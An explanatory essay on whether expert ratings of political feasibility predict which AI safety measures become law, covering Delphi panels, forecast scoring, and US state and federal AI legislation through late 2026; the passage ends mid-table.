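# Can experts predict which AI safety measures will become law?

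## What a feasibility rating claims and how a forecast of a law is scored

Political feasibility is how far a government could adopt a measure, given the people and institutions that would have to agree to it. In AI policy, the measures are mostly safety rules, such as requiring companies that build advanced AI models to let outsiders audit them, hold a licence, or report serious incidents to a regulator. Researchers now ask panels of specialists to score such proposals for feasibility, commonly from 1 to 5, and often for desirability too. The questions here are whether measures with high scores become law more often than those with low scores, and whether experts who think a measure is hopeless also start to think less of its merits. Nobody appears to have checked the scores against later legislation, so we have to rely on indirect evidence from the record of bills, forecasters whose predictions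 were scored for accuracy, and experiments on judgment.

The scores inform policy advice. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research institute RAND, consulted 24 US experts on 11 categories of measure and then suggested that decisionmakers concentrate on the more promising ones that need no federal action. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, with the stated hope of informing regulation. Such advice can change a measure's chances of becoming law. If funders stop paying for work on audits because audits scored low, fewer people will push for them, making the low score partly self-fulfilling.

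### Four judgments that surveys run together

An expert could be asked four different questions about a rule requiring outside auditors to test every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) before release. Technical feasibility is whether auditors know how to run tests that would catch a dangerous model. Political feasibility is whether Congress, the president and the affected companies could come to accept the rule. The probability of enactment is the chance that a binding law containing the rule exists by a given date. Desirability is how good it would be to have the rule. The expert can give quite different answers to these questions without contradicting herself, so a survey that asks only "how feasible is this?" leaves her to choose which one to answer.

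This confusion was already present in 1975, when *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* argued that analysts used "political feasibility" far more loosely than "technical feasibility" and mixed it up with political cost and political opportunity. It proposed that analysts name the constraint they had in mind: too few political resources, limits on who may bear the costs and receive the benefits, or the rules of the institutions themselves. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, had instead defined political feasibility as, among other things, a probability distribution attached to each policy alternative and sensitive to time. Anyone who accepts Dror's definition can treat a feasibility rating as a rough forecast, but many philosophers who have since worked on the concept would not treat it that way.

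Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, call an action feasible if the agent would have a reasonable probability of success, given that the agent tried. They count governments as agents. They reject two simpler definitions. Feasible cannot just mean logically possible, since no law of logic or physics stops a person with no medical training from performing successful brain surgery, and nobody would call that feasible. It also cannot mean likely enough. In their counterexample, a lazy father will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on the morning of his daughter's hockey game, though he could easily go. Attending is feasible but very improbable, because he won't try. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), start from a similar rough idea, that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about.

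Legislatures are full of lazy fathers. A committee chair with other priorities can leave a bill unscheduled for two years, and the bill dies although it might have passed on the floor. Suppose that no law passes without a serious attempt. Then

P(law by a date) = P(serious attempt by that date) × P(success, given the attempt).

With invented numbers: if a licensing law has a 5% chance of a serious attempt and a 40% chance of success once somebody makes one, its probability is 2%. An incident-reporting law with a 60% chance of an attempt and only a 10% chance of success comes out at 6%. Licensing is four times as feasible on the conditional reading and a third as probable. (Real data make this harder than it looks. Sponsors tend to push the bills they think they can win, so the success rate of bills that somebody pushed is probably higher than the rate that the neglected ones would have had.)

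The conditional reading also faces an objection, pressed by Southwood and Gilabert (2016), about agents who cannot bring themselves to act. Such a person would succeed if she tried, so the conditional analysis counts the action as feasible, which seems wrong if she cannot try. Southwood and Gilabert argue that a standard defence against the objection either fails to solve the problem or lets in other counterexamples. Such cases are not unusual in politics. If the members of a majority party cannot bring themselves to defy an industry or a president, it is not obvious whether a law they have the votes to pass is feasible.

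A feasibility rating also depends on who is assumed to be trying to pass the law. Brennan and Southwood remark that people who say "we ought to" often have some particular "they" in mind. For Congress as a whole, trying to pass a bill more or less consists of voting for it, so almost any constitutional bill is feasible. For one senator or a coalition of advocacy groups, the odds of success after an honest attempt are far worse. Two experts who agree on every fact about Washington can therefore rate the same bill 4 and 2 because one had Congress in mind and the other a lobbyist.

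### The Delphi method

Many of the ratings come from Delphi studies. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes the usual procedure. A small team sends a questionnaire to a larger group, summarises the replies, and writes a new questionnaire based on them. Respondents get at least one chance to reconsider their answers after seeing what the group thinks. They stay anonymous to some degree, which removes several common problems with committees: loud members taking over, junior members not contradicting their superiors, and people being unable to back down from positions they took in public. The method is widely used for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts.

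Early Delphi studies mostly sought agreement among similar experts on technical topics. In 1969 Murray Turoff introduced a variant, the policy Delphi, with a nearly opposite aim. He held that on a policy issue there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees", and that the organiser should draw out the strongest opposing views so that a decisionmaker can see all the options and the arguments for each. Consensus was optional, and a sponsor might even ask for a design that discouraged it. A panel recruited for its disagreements can be excellent at exposing arguments while its average score is a poor forecast, because the average depends on how many advocates of each kind the organiser invited.

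Turoff wanted respondents to rate every option for both desirability and feasibility. He expected many options to come out desirable but unfeasible, or the reverse, and thought these would start a discussion. His feasibility scale, however, combined technical and political obstacles. To be rated "definitely feasible", an option had to need no research and development, face no political roadblocks and be acceptable to the public. An expert who thinks that auditing methods are ready but Congress is hostile will therefore mark down an auditing requirement, as will one who thinks Congress is willing but the methods don't exist, and the tally won't show their different reasons. Turoff did suggest a way around this, which was to take the options that people found desirable and ask separately how probable each would be if certain actions were taken. That is very close to the conditional reading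 that philosophers arrived at decades later.

His scales also had no midpoint, because he thought a neutral answer added very little to a policy debate. People without a view could only choose "no judgment". Five-point scales bring the midpoint back, and a 3 can mean that the respondent sees even odds, has no idea, or thinks the question is badly put. Some researchers also still treat probability and feasibility as the same thing. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a policy Delphi on European AI rules from the think tank Demos Helsinki, asked how likely various developments were, then reported the answers as showing which policies were "less probable and feasible".

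### What counts as becoming law

A forecast needs an outcome that outsiders can check. A US federal statute normally requires the House and Senate to pass the same text and the president to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A state statute goes through one state's legislature and governor, and Congress can preempt it by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a regulation, the Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) agree on a text, and the result binds people in every member state without further national legislation.

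Unlike a statute, an executive order needs no vote in Congress. A president issues it alone, to direct federal agencies under powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already grant, and a successor can revoke it alone. Agencies can also write binding rules, but only within the authority that a statute gives them. A forecaster who said that Congress would not require audits is still right if an agency starts requiring them the next month. A forecast that audits were "unlikely to be adopted" would be hard to score in that case, because it doesn't specify whether an agency rule counts as adoption.

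The choice of outcome also determines the base rate, the share of similar proposals that became law in the past. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150, or about one in eight, became law. That count uses a broad definition of AI legislation that includes bills on deepfakes, and bills on frontier models may pass less often.

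### Scoring a forecast

Suppose forecasters estimate the probability that each of 100 bills will pass, and four bills pass. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each bill's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the bill passed and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

A forecaster who gives every bill a 0% chance has no error on the 96 bills that fail and an error of 1 on each of the four that pass, so the score is 4/100, or 0.040. Giving every bill 4% produces a squared error of 0.04² = 0.0016 on each failure and 0.96² = 0.9216 on each success. These add up to 3.84 over 100 bills, for a score of about 0.038. A forecaster who knows a bit about the legislature gives 30% to ten bills, three of which pass, and about 1.1%, or one in ninety, to the rest, one of which passes. Her squared errors add up to 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.10 on the ten and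 about 0.99 on the ninety, for a score of about 0.031. The last row of the table shows a forecaster who picks the same ten bills but is much too confident that they will pass.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for all 100 bills | 0.0400 |
| 4% for all 100 bills | 0.0384 |
| 30% for ten bills, 1.1% for ninety | 0.0309 |
| 90% for the same ten bills, 1.1% for ninety | 0.0669 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The forecaster who gave every bill a 4% chance is perfectly calibrated, because 4% of the bills passed. But he lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the bills that pass than to those that fail. The woman with the 30% list has both. Her average probability was 23% for the bills that passed and 3% for those that failed, and her score is about a fifth better than that of a forecaster who gives every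 bill the base rate. Her overconfident colleague sorts the bills exactly as well as she does, but his score is far worse than that of the man who gave every bill a 0% chance.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the score for rain forecasts. His paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), sums over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2. The version in the table is half the original score. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". A forecaster with no skill does best by quoting the base rate.

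Percentage correct is a more natural measure, but it doesn't impose the same discipline on forecasters. A forecaster who says "It won't pass" of all 100 bills is right 96 times. The 30% forecaster also gets 96 right if her probabilities are rounded to yes or no, because she never went above 50%. She gets no credit for what she knows. Meteorologists learned this from John Finley, who issued 2,803 tornado forecasts in the 1880s and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% of them were accurate. According to the US weather agency NOAA, he would have been right 98.2% of the time by never forecasting a tornado.

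Luck can also strongly affect scores for rare events. If one of the three bills that passed from the informed forecaster's list of ten had failed, and one more of the other ninety had passed, she would have scored 0.0367. Those two changes among 100 bills would have erased most of her lead over the base rate. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists that maintains a guide to these methods, advises putting error bounds on any score, above all for rare events. It also distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but hardly any value. The 30% list is wrong about most of its bills if it is read as a list of yes-or-no predictions, but an advocacy group with enough staff to follow all ten would have been following three of the four bills that became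 law.

A rating of "2 out of 5" can't be scored this way until someone converts it to a probability. Read as a fraction, it is 40%. If the scale runs evenly from 0% at 1 to 100% at 5, it is 25%. An expert who knows how few bills pass may have meant 4%. If the measure fails, these probabilities score 0.16, 0.0625 and 0.0016, a hundredfold range that comes entirely from the choice of conversion. The date matters as much. RAND's panel thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely in the near term, which meant five to ten years from early 2025, so even a precise percentage might not be scorable until 2035. One can score a forecast such as "a 4% chance that a federal statute requiring outside audits of frontier models is in force on 31 December 2028".

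A weaker test, which needs no percentages, is whether the measures a panel rated higher became law more often than those it rated lower. This tests discrimination but not calibration. It still requires a deadline and an agreed meaning of "became law", and some measures must pass while others don't. If none of a panel's 11 categories has produced a statute by the deadline, every ranking of them does equally well.

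## Expert panels that rated AI safety measures

Third-party audits of AI models ranked near the top of one expert survey and near the bottom of another a few months later. In the 2024 survey of 76 experts on 27 measures, the three measures with the strongest support were pre-release third-party audits, pre-release risk assessments, and incident reporting. RAND's panel of US experts, which answered online in January and February 2025, rated mandatory audits among the least promising of its 11 categories.

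The two groups may not have disagreed about audits. The 76 experts judged whether a measure would reduce the risks in their own field and whether developers had the technical means to implement it. Nobody asked them whether a legislature would require it. Technical feasibility does affect a bill's chances somewhat, since a bill that demands tests nobody knows how to run is easier to oppose. But the 2024 scores are not direct evidence that audits could become law.

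### American views on voluntary and mandatory measures

Romanosky and colleagues used a three-round panel to study which kinds of law and policy would push AI developers to act in ways that reduce the risk of catastrophes such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control over AI. The panel's most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on actors. For most categories, the panel was unsure about both desirability and feasibility.

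Rating a measure "promising" combines several judgments. A category can score badly because experts think it wouldn't work, would do harm, or wouldn't be adopted by any government. Politics can't fully explain the panel's pessimism, because the experts also doubted that law would do much to change the behaviour of the people it targeted. A summary of Romanosky and colleagues on the website ThinkTankWeekly gives average effectiveness scores by the type of person a measure is meant to influence: 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, as such scales usually do, even the developers' score is barely above the midpoint.

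The panel's ranking is hard to compare with later statutes because one of its two favourites, voluntary standards, cannot become law. A standard that the law requires is no longer voluntary, and it falls into a category that the panel ranked near the bottom. The other favourite, incentives to find and disclose risks, includes bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they test a model in good faith. A legislature could write a safe harbour into law.

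The order may partly reflect how many people have to agree to each measure. A company can adopt a voluntary standard by itself, while a federal audit requirement needs both chambers of Congress and the president. It is reasonable for a feasibility rating to reflect this difference, but one could have worked it out without a panel. A forecaster would rather know which compulsory measure has the best chance, and the panel gave similar ratings to the three it ranked last.

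By the end, the participants had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. Participants in a Delphi study read one another's arguments, so the natural explanation is that the pessimists' arguments were more persuasive. Political news could also have lowered the scores participants gave in February, because Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety the same day.

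An average rating can also fall because people leave the panel. RAND counts 24 experts, while ThinkTankWeekly counts 16. The smaller number may include only those who stayed to the last round, or it may be a mistake. If eight people did leave, the effect on the average depends on how they had rated the measure. For example, if eight of 24 experts rate a measure 4 and the other 16 rate it 2, the average is 2.67. If the eight who rated it 4 leave, the average falls to 2 although nobody has changed their mind.

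The two accounts also differ on desirability, which matters more. According to ThinkTankWeekly, the experts considered nearly all the categories desirable and doubted only whether the current political environment would allow them. If so, they separated what they wanted from what they expected, as Turoff had hoped respondents would. RAND's own summary describes limited optimism about both desirability and feasibility. It doesn't make clear whether the experts disliked the measures themselves or let their doubts about Congress affect their view of the measures. RAND's wording deserves more trust because RAND ran the study.

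### What European experts wanted and what they expected

The policy Delphi from Demos Helsinki has paired scores for the same statements. In April 2024, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts on European digital policy. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second. The 29 different people who responded were nine academics, ten people from NGOs and think tanks, seven policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and three people from industry.

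Eight items in the first questionnaire described a possible future, such as the EU setting up citizen panels or similar bodies to help govern AI. Respondents rated how likely and how desirable each one was, from 1 (very unlikely or undesirable) to 5 (very likely or desirable). The table gives the average scores, with the statements shortened. The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, and the AI Office is the Commission body that helps enforce it.

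| Statement | Probability | Desirability | Desirability minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance of AI, through treaties or international bodies, by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 | +1.47 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 | +1.32 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's success | 3.09 | 3.95 | +0.86 |
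| A powerful, well-resourced AI Office within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 | +0.68 |
| Severe restrictions on larger and more capable models, for safety reasons, in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 | +0.65 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach stays appropriate as AI improves | 3.10 | 3.70 | +0.60 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and workers elsewhere | 2.64 | 1.86 | −0.78 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 | −2.51 |

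Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a "desirability-probability gap": the policies the experts most wanted were among those they thought least realistic. The researchers attribute it largely to slow lawmaking. One respondent pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and people still called it rushed. Ojanen and colleagues also think talk of an AI race narrows the options, since a government that believes in the race will see many of the desirable policies as ways of losing it. They also cite a remark attributed to Jean-Claude Juncker, the former president of the Commission, that politicians know what to do but not how to get re-elected after doing it.

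The panel expected less of the good outcome and more of the worst outcome than it wanted. The size of this gap is harder to interpret because a point of desirability isn't equivalent to a point of probability. The differences in the last column show only the gap's direction.

The probability scores were not especially low, either. Robust global governance of AI within about six years scored 2.91, just under the midpoint, which the questionnaire labelled "neutral". If the scale ran evenly from 0% to 100%, that score would mean a 48% chance, which is very optimistic and probably not what the panel meant. Still, about 28% of respondents called it likely or very likely. The panel looks pessimistic compared with what it wanted, but someone sceptical of treaties might have found its forecasts rather hopeful.

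The panel was lukewarm about severe restrictions on powerful models, the item closest to a frontier safety measure, and doubted they would happen. Of the six developments the panel favoured, this had the lowest probability and the lowest desirability: 48% called it desirable or very desirable, 29% were neutral and 24% thought it undesirable. The gap between desirability and probability is therefore widest for treaties and citizen participation. One respondent objected that safety was too narrow a reason to restrict models when the main danger was a few companies gathering too much power.

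Ojanen and colleagues add that later events confirmed several findings, such as the absence of concrete safety restrictions on large models. This is the closest thing to a check on any of these ratings, but it is a weak one. While 46% of respondents had called severe restrictions unlikely or very unlikely, 41% had chosen the neutral answer. The statement they rated is also vague about what counts as "severely restricted" and how long "the next few years" last.

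The study had two rounds, but it doesn't show how experts revise their scores, because the second questionnaire asked about more specific policy options instead of repeating the first ratings. The researchers also didn't give respondents the full first-round results, and they let new people join, so only 12 of the 19 second-round respondents had answered before. This design suits a policy Delphi, but it means that each probability score is a first answer from about 20 people, who had no chance to reconsider it after seeing what the others thought.

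Some questions didn't work as intended. When the researchers asked respondents to score the importance of five goals for EU policy, some took it as a ranking and used each number once. The answers could not be compared, so the researchers left the item out of their main results. Citizen participation did well when respondents rated its desirability but came last, by a small margin, when they had to rank it against four other priorities. The researchers suggest that doubts about feasibility may have pushed it down. If so, the experts were considering feasibility in a question that was only about importance.

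In the second round, 80% of the European panel disagreed with continued reliance on industry self-regulation, with an average rating of 1.95 out of 5. One respondent remarked that AI companies in the UK had promised early access for testing and then not provided it. Voluntary standards ranked highest with the American panel, but the Americans were asked to take account of what was feasible, while the Europeans were saying what the EU should do. Ojanen and colleagues report that their experts also saw softer, voluntary measures as more probable, so the two panels expected much the same thing.

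### Foreign policy experts on governments and accidents

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports on a much larger survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organisation and think tank. The survey collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026 from CFR members and a network of foreign policy institutes in other countries. It was a single survey, not a Delphi study. Respondents judged how AI would be governed in general and did not rate particular safety measures, so the survey is useful here as evidence of what well-informed people expect from governments.

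The experts expect little coherence in international AI governance by 2035. They rated it on a scale from 0, where each major country would run its own competing framework, to 100, where all would follow common rules with a way to enforce them. The average score was 32, and more than 80% gave a score below 50.

Governance could be fragmented even if many AI safety laws pass. If the United States, the EU and China each passed a strict audit requirement with incompatible rules, audits would be mandatory in all three places but governance would still be badly fragmented. The answers are therefore far more relevant to the chances of a treaty than to those of a statute.

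The survey's best-known figure is that only 5% of respondents thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI by 2035. In the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, they rated regulatory bodies, courts and civic infrastructure "in different countries" on a five-point scale from "badly lagging" to "broadly keeping pace". The question came in a part of the survey that 119 people never reached, so if all 237 who finished answered it, the 5% are about a dozen people.

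That is still a lopsided result, but it isn't a forecast about any law. A government could pass ten AI statutes by 2035 and still lag badly behind the technology, or pass none and keep pace through courts and existing agencies. An expert who thinks institutions will lag might even expect more legislation than her colleagues do, if she believes governments that fall behind pass laws in a panic.

The other widely quoted figure comes from a question that listed seven events and asked how much each would shift the respondent's estimates if it happened within the next three years. In the full results, more than 70% answered that a serious AI accident or a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, write that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely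 trigger for change, but the questionnaire didn't ask for the most likely trigger.

These answers describe what would follow an accident and include no estimate of how probable an accident is. A respondent who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance could have ticked the same box as one who expected it soon. For example, the list includes a binding treaty, which would make governance more coherent almost by definition, but few people would call a treaty likely for that reason. Finding the most likely trigger would require both the probability of each event and the size of its effect, and the survey measured only the effect.

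Even so, the corrected finding matters for anyone who uses feasibility ratings. Only 9% of respondents thought that an accident would have minimal consequences for governance, against 35% for large protests over AI. If the majority is right about accidents, the feasibility of strict measures depends heavily on an event whose timing a panel can't know. An expert might believe that mandatory audits have a 2% chance of passing in ordinary times and a 60% chance after a disaster, but she can give only one score. If she answers for ordinary times, she will give a 1, which leaves out the effect of a disaster. If she put the chance of a disaster before the deadline at 10%, her overall probability would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%, almost four times the figure for ordinary times.

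### Who answered, and on what scale

Small panels can't rank measures reliably. In the European study, 22 people's probability scores for global governance had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error of the average is about 0.2. If the 22 had been drawn at random from a larger pool of experts, the usual margin of error would be about 0.4 either way. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The panel's average probability scores for global governance, citizen participation and severe restrictions lie between 2.68 and 2.91, a spread well within that margin. The gap of 1.47 between the desirability and the probability of global governance is far outside it. The panel can therefore show that experts want more than they expect, but it can't show which of the three measures is most likely to happen, and a comparison with later laws would need that ranking.

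Saeri and colleagues took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. The experts directly rated the probability of harms from 24 AI risks, but not the probability that any safety measure would be adopted.

A large panel can still be unrepresentative, as the CFR survey shows. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84% were in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Overall, 54% expected that many actors, rather than a few, would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. But 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected only a few, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. Without the oldest group, a majority would have expected only a few. That question was about technology, but there is no reason to think opinions about legislation are free of the same effect. Respondents also rated themselves more familiar with international relations than with AI. 73% said they were familiar or deeply familiar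 with international relations, and 39% said so of technical developments in AI.

Few panelists came from industry. Only three of the 29 Europeans worked for companies, and about 10% of the CFR respondents who named their sector worked for AI labs or infrastructure firms. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given their panel greater faith in formal regulation. It probably affects feasibility scores too. Resistance from AI companies can stop a bill, and people inside those companies know which rules they would fight and which they would reluctantly accept, while academics have to guess. But inviting more lobbyists could bias the scores, because a company that opposes an audit requirement has an incentive to rate it infeasible.

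The categories are so broad that they would be a problem even for a perfectly chosen panel. "Mandatory audits" could mean that a company must hire an auditor and publish a summary, or that it can't release a model until a government-approved auditor has passed it. A legislature might pass the mild version but never consider the strict one. Each expert scores the version they have in mind, so the average may describe a law that none of them imagined. The European item on global governance is also too broad, because either treaties or "governance bodies" would satisfy it, and setting up a new UN committee is much easier than ratifying a treaty.

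One question in the CFR survey avoids most of these faults. Respondents rated how likely it is that a multilateral treaty will be in force by 2035 that places legally binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI and includes verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. The question has a date, and lawyers could mostly agree on whether such a treaty was in force. But the possible answers run from "very unlikely" to "very likely". If no such treaty is in force at the end of 2035, everyone who ticked "unlikely" will have been right, with no way to tell who meant 3% and who meant 30%.

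## The legislative record since the panels met

RAND's panel finished in February 2025. By December 2026, Illinois had required audits of the largest AI developers, although the panel had rated mandatory audits among its least promising measures. The panel had rated government restrictions on actors about as badly, but the Commerce Department imposed them without any new law, using export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models. As the panel expected, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive statute on frontier AI.

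### California's veto and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, four months before the panel met. The veto was the best-known defeat of an AI safety bill in the United States. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that sell them computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them.

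Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to cover. It used a model's cost and the computing power behind it, so it would have applied strict standards to harmless uses of a large model and left out a small, specialised one that might be just as dangerous. He did not object to regulation itself, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

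Anyone who read that letter could have expected a second attempt. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the three most significant bills that followed: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Michigan's AI Transparency Act. It found that state efforts had moved from liability (making companies pay for harm their models cause) towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. All three bills would have made major developers publish their policies for assessing and reducing risk.

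The California Senate accepted the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). According to an analysis from the California Legislature (2025), the law mainly requires publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, and reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report safety violations.

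Newsom signed SB 53 even though it still uses computing power to decide which models it covers, a feature he had criticised at length a year earlier. A forecaster who took his stated reasons at face value would have predicted another veto. SB 53 did, however, demand less of companies than the bill he had vetoed. One governor and two bills are thin evidence, but they suggest that the burden on industry mattered more than the drafting flaw he described.

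New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by the legislative tracking company MultiState, reports that advocates had pushed for third-party audits, but that neither the California law nor the New York one kept the requirement.

Accounts disagree about whether New York requires an independent audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* repeats a news agency's statement that the state requires a single one once a developer is large enough for the law to cover it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, finds nothing in California or New York law comparable to the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins and MultiState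 are more likely to be right, since they read statutes professionally. If the news agency was right, a state required an audit only ten months after RAND's panel finished.

### Audits become compulsory in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to the news site MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, 17 months after the panel's last round. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must each hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks.

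Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

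It requires much less on safety itself. The company writes its own framework, including the thresholds for considering a model dangerous, and the auditor checks whether the company followed it. A developer that sets lax thresholds and follows them should get a clean report. The audit provisions also don't give anyone the power to hold back a model. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

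This is close to the mild kind of "mandatory audit" and far from the kind that could block a release. RAND's experts may have had either in mind. Only five Illinois legislators voted against the measure, so a rating of 1 out of 5 looks badly mistaken if the expert meant the mild kind. The Illinois result doesn't disprove the same rating for the strict kind.

Part of the explanation is that not all AI companies resisted. Zimmermann (2026) notes in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May. The audit clause drew objections during the debate, and PYMNTS mentions TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, in connection with them. An expert who assumed in early 2025 that the leading labs would fight any audit mandate would have been wrong about Anthropic and OpenAI.

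The other part is that a measure that fails in one state can be tried in another, and the panel gave "mandatory audits" a single rating to cover all of these attempts. Suppose 20 legislatures each had a 5% chance a year of passing an audit law, independently of one another. The chance of at least one passing a law within two years would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. For Congress alone, with the same 5% a year, it would be about 10%. These numbers are invented, and real states are not independent, since Illinois built on the California and New York laws. But an expert can think an audit law is unlikely in almost every legislature and still expect one to pass somewhere.

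One state's law can also have a large effect on the whole country. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), a law firm's summary, treats the three similar state laws as a de facto national standard because developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, but a developer is unlikely to run separate safety frameworks for different states, so the Illinois auditor will in effect be checking the developer's practices nationally.

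A law can change before it takes effect. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination by automated systems. The state enacted it in May 2024 and then delayed its provisions until at least June 2026. The audits required by the Illinois Act start almost 18 months after its signing. The Act lets developers comply by following a federal law instead, if that law requires incident reports and independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's. Congress could also override the Illinois law altogether.

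### Congress and the power of the states

RAND's panel had expected progress to come from states and from voluntary measures. State progress depended on Congress leaving states free to legislate, which was in doubt in 2025. The House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee worried that the provision broke the Byrd rule, which limits what Congress can put in such a bill. The committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition for states that wanted funds from a federal broadband programme.

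On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstated opposition to the idea, since Ted Cruz, whose committee had written the Senate text, voted with the majority after a compromise to save the provision collapsed. In December President Trump issued an executive order that, like the moratorium, threatened to withhold broadband money from states with AI laws. It also told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Six months later, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld any money. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, including some by Republicans.

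The next attempt to override state laws included safety rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. In some respects it went further than the state laws. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that its definition of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have been harmed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption of state laws made it worse than nothing as written.

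On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a narrower bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Jay Obernolte's office. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that it would require large developers to undergo independent audits. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill, said it would take precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. In September Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that makes a similar trade. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models,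 and it would override state AI laws.

By December the bargain had gone. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three serious proposals then on the table and find that none would preempt stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

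| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
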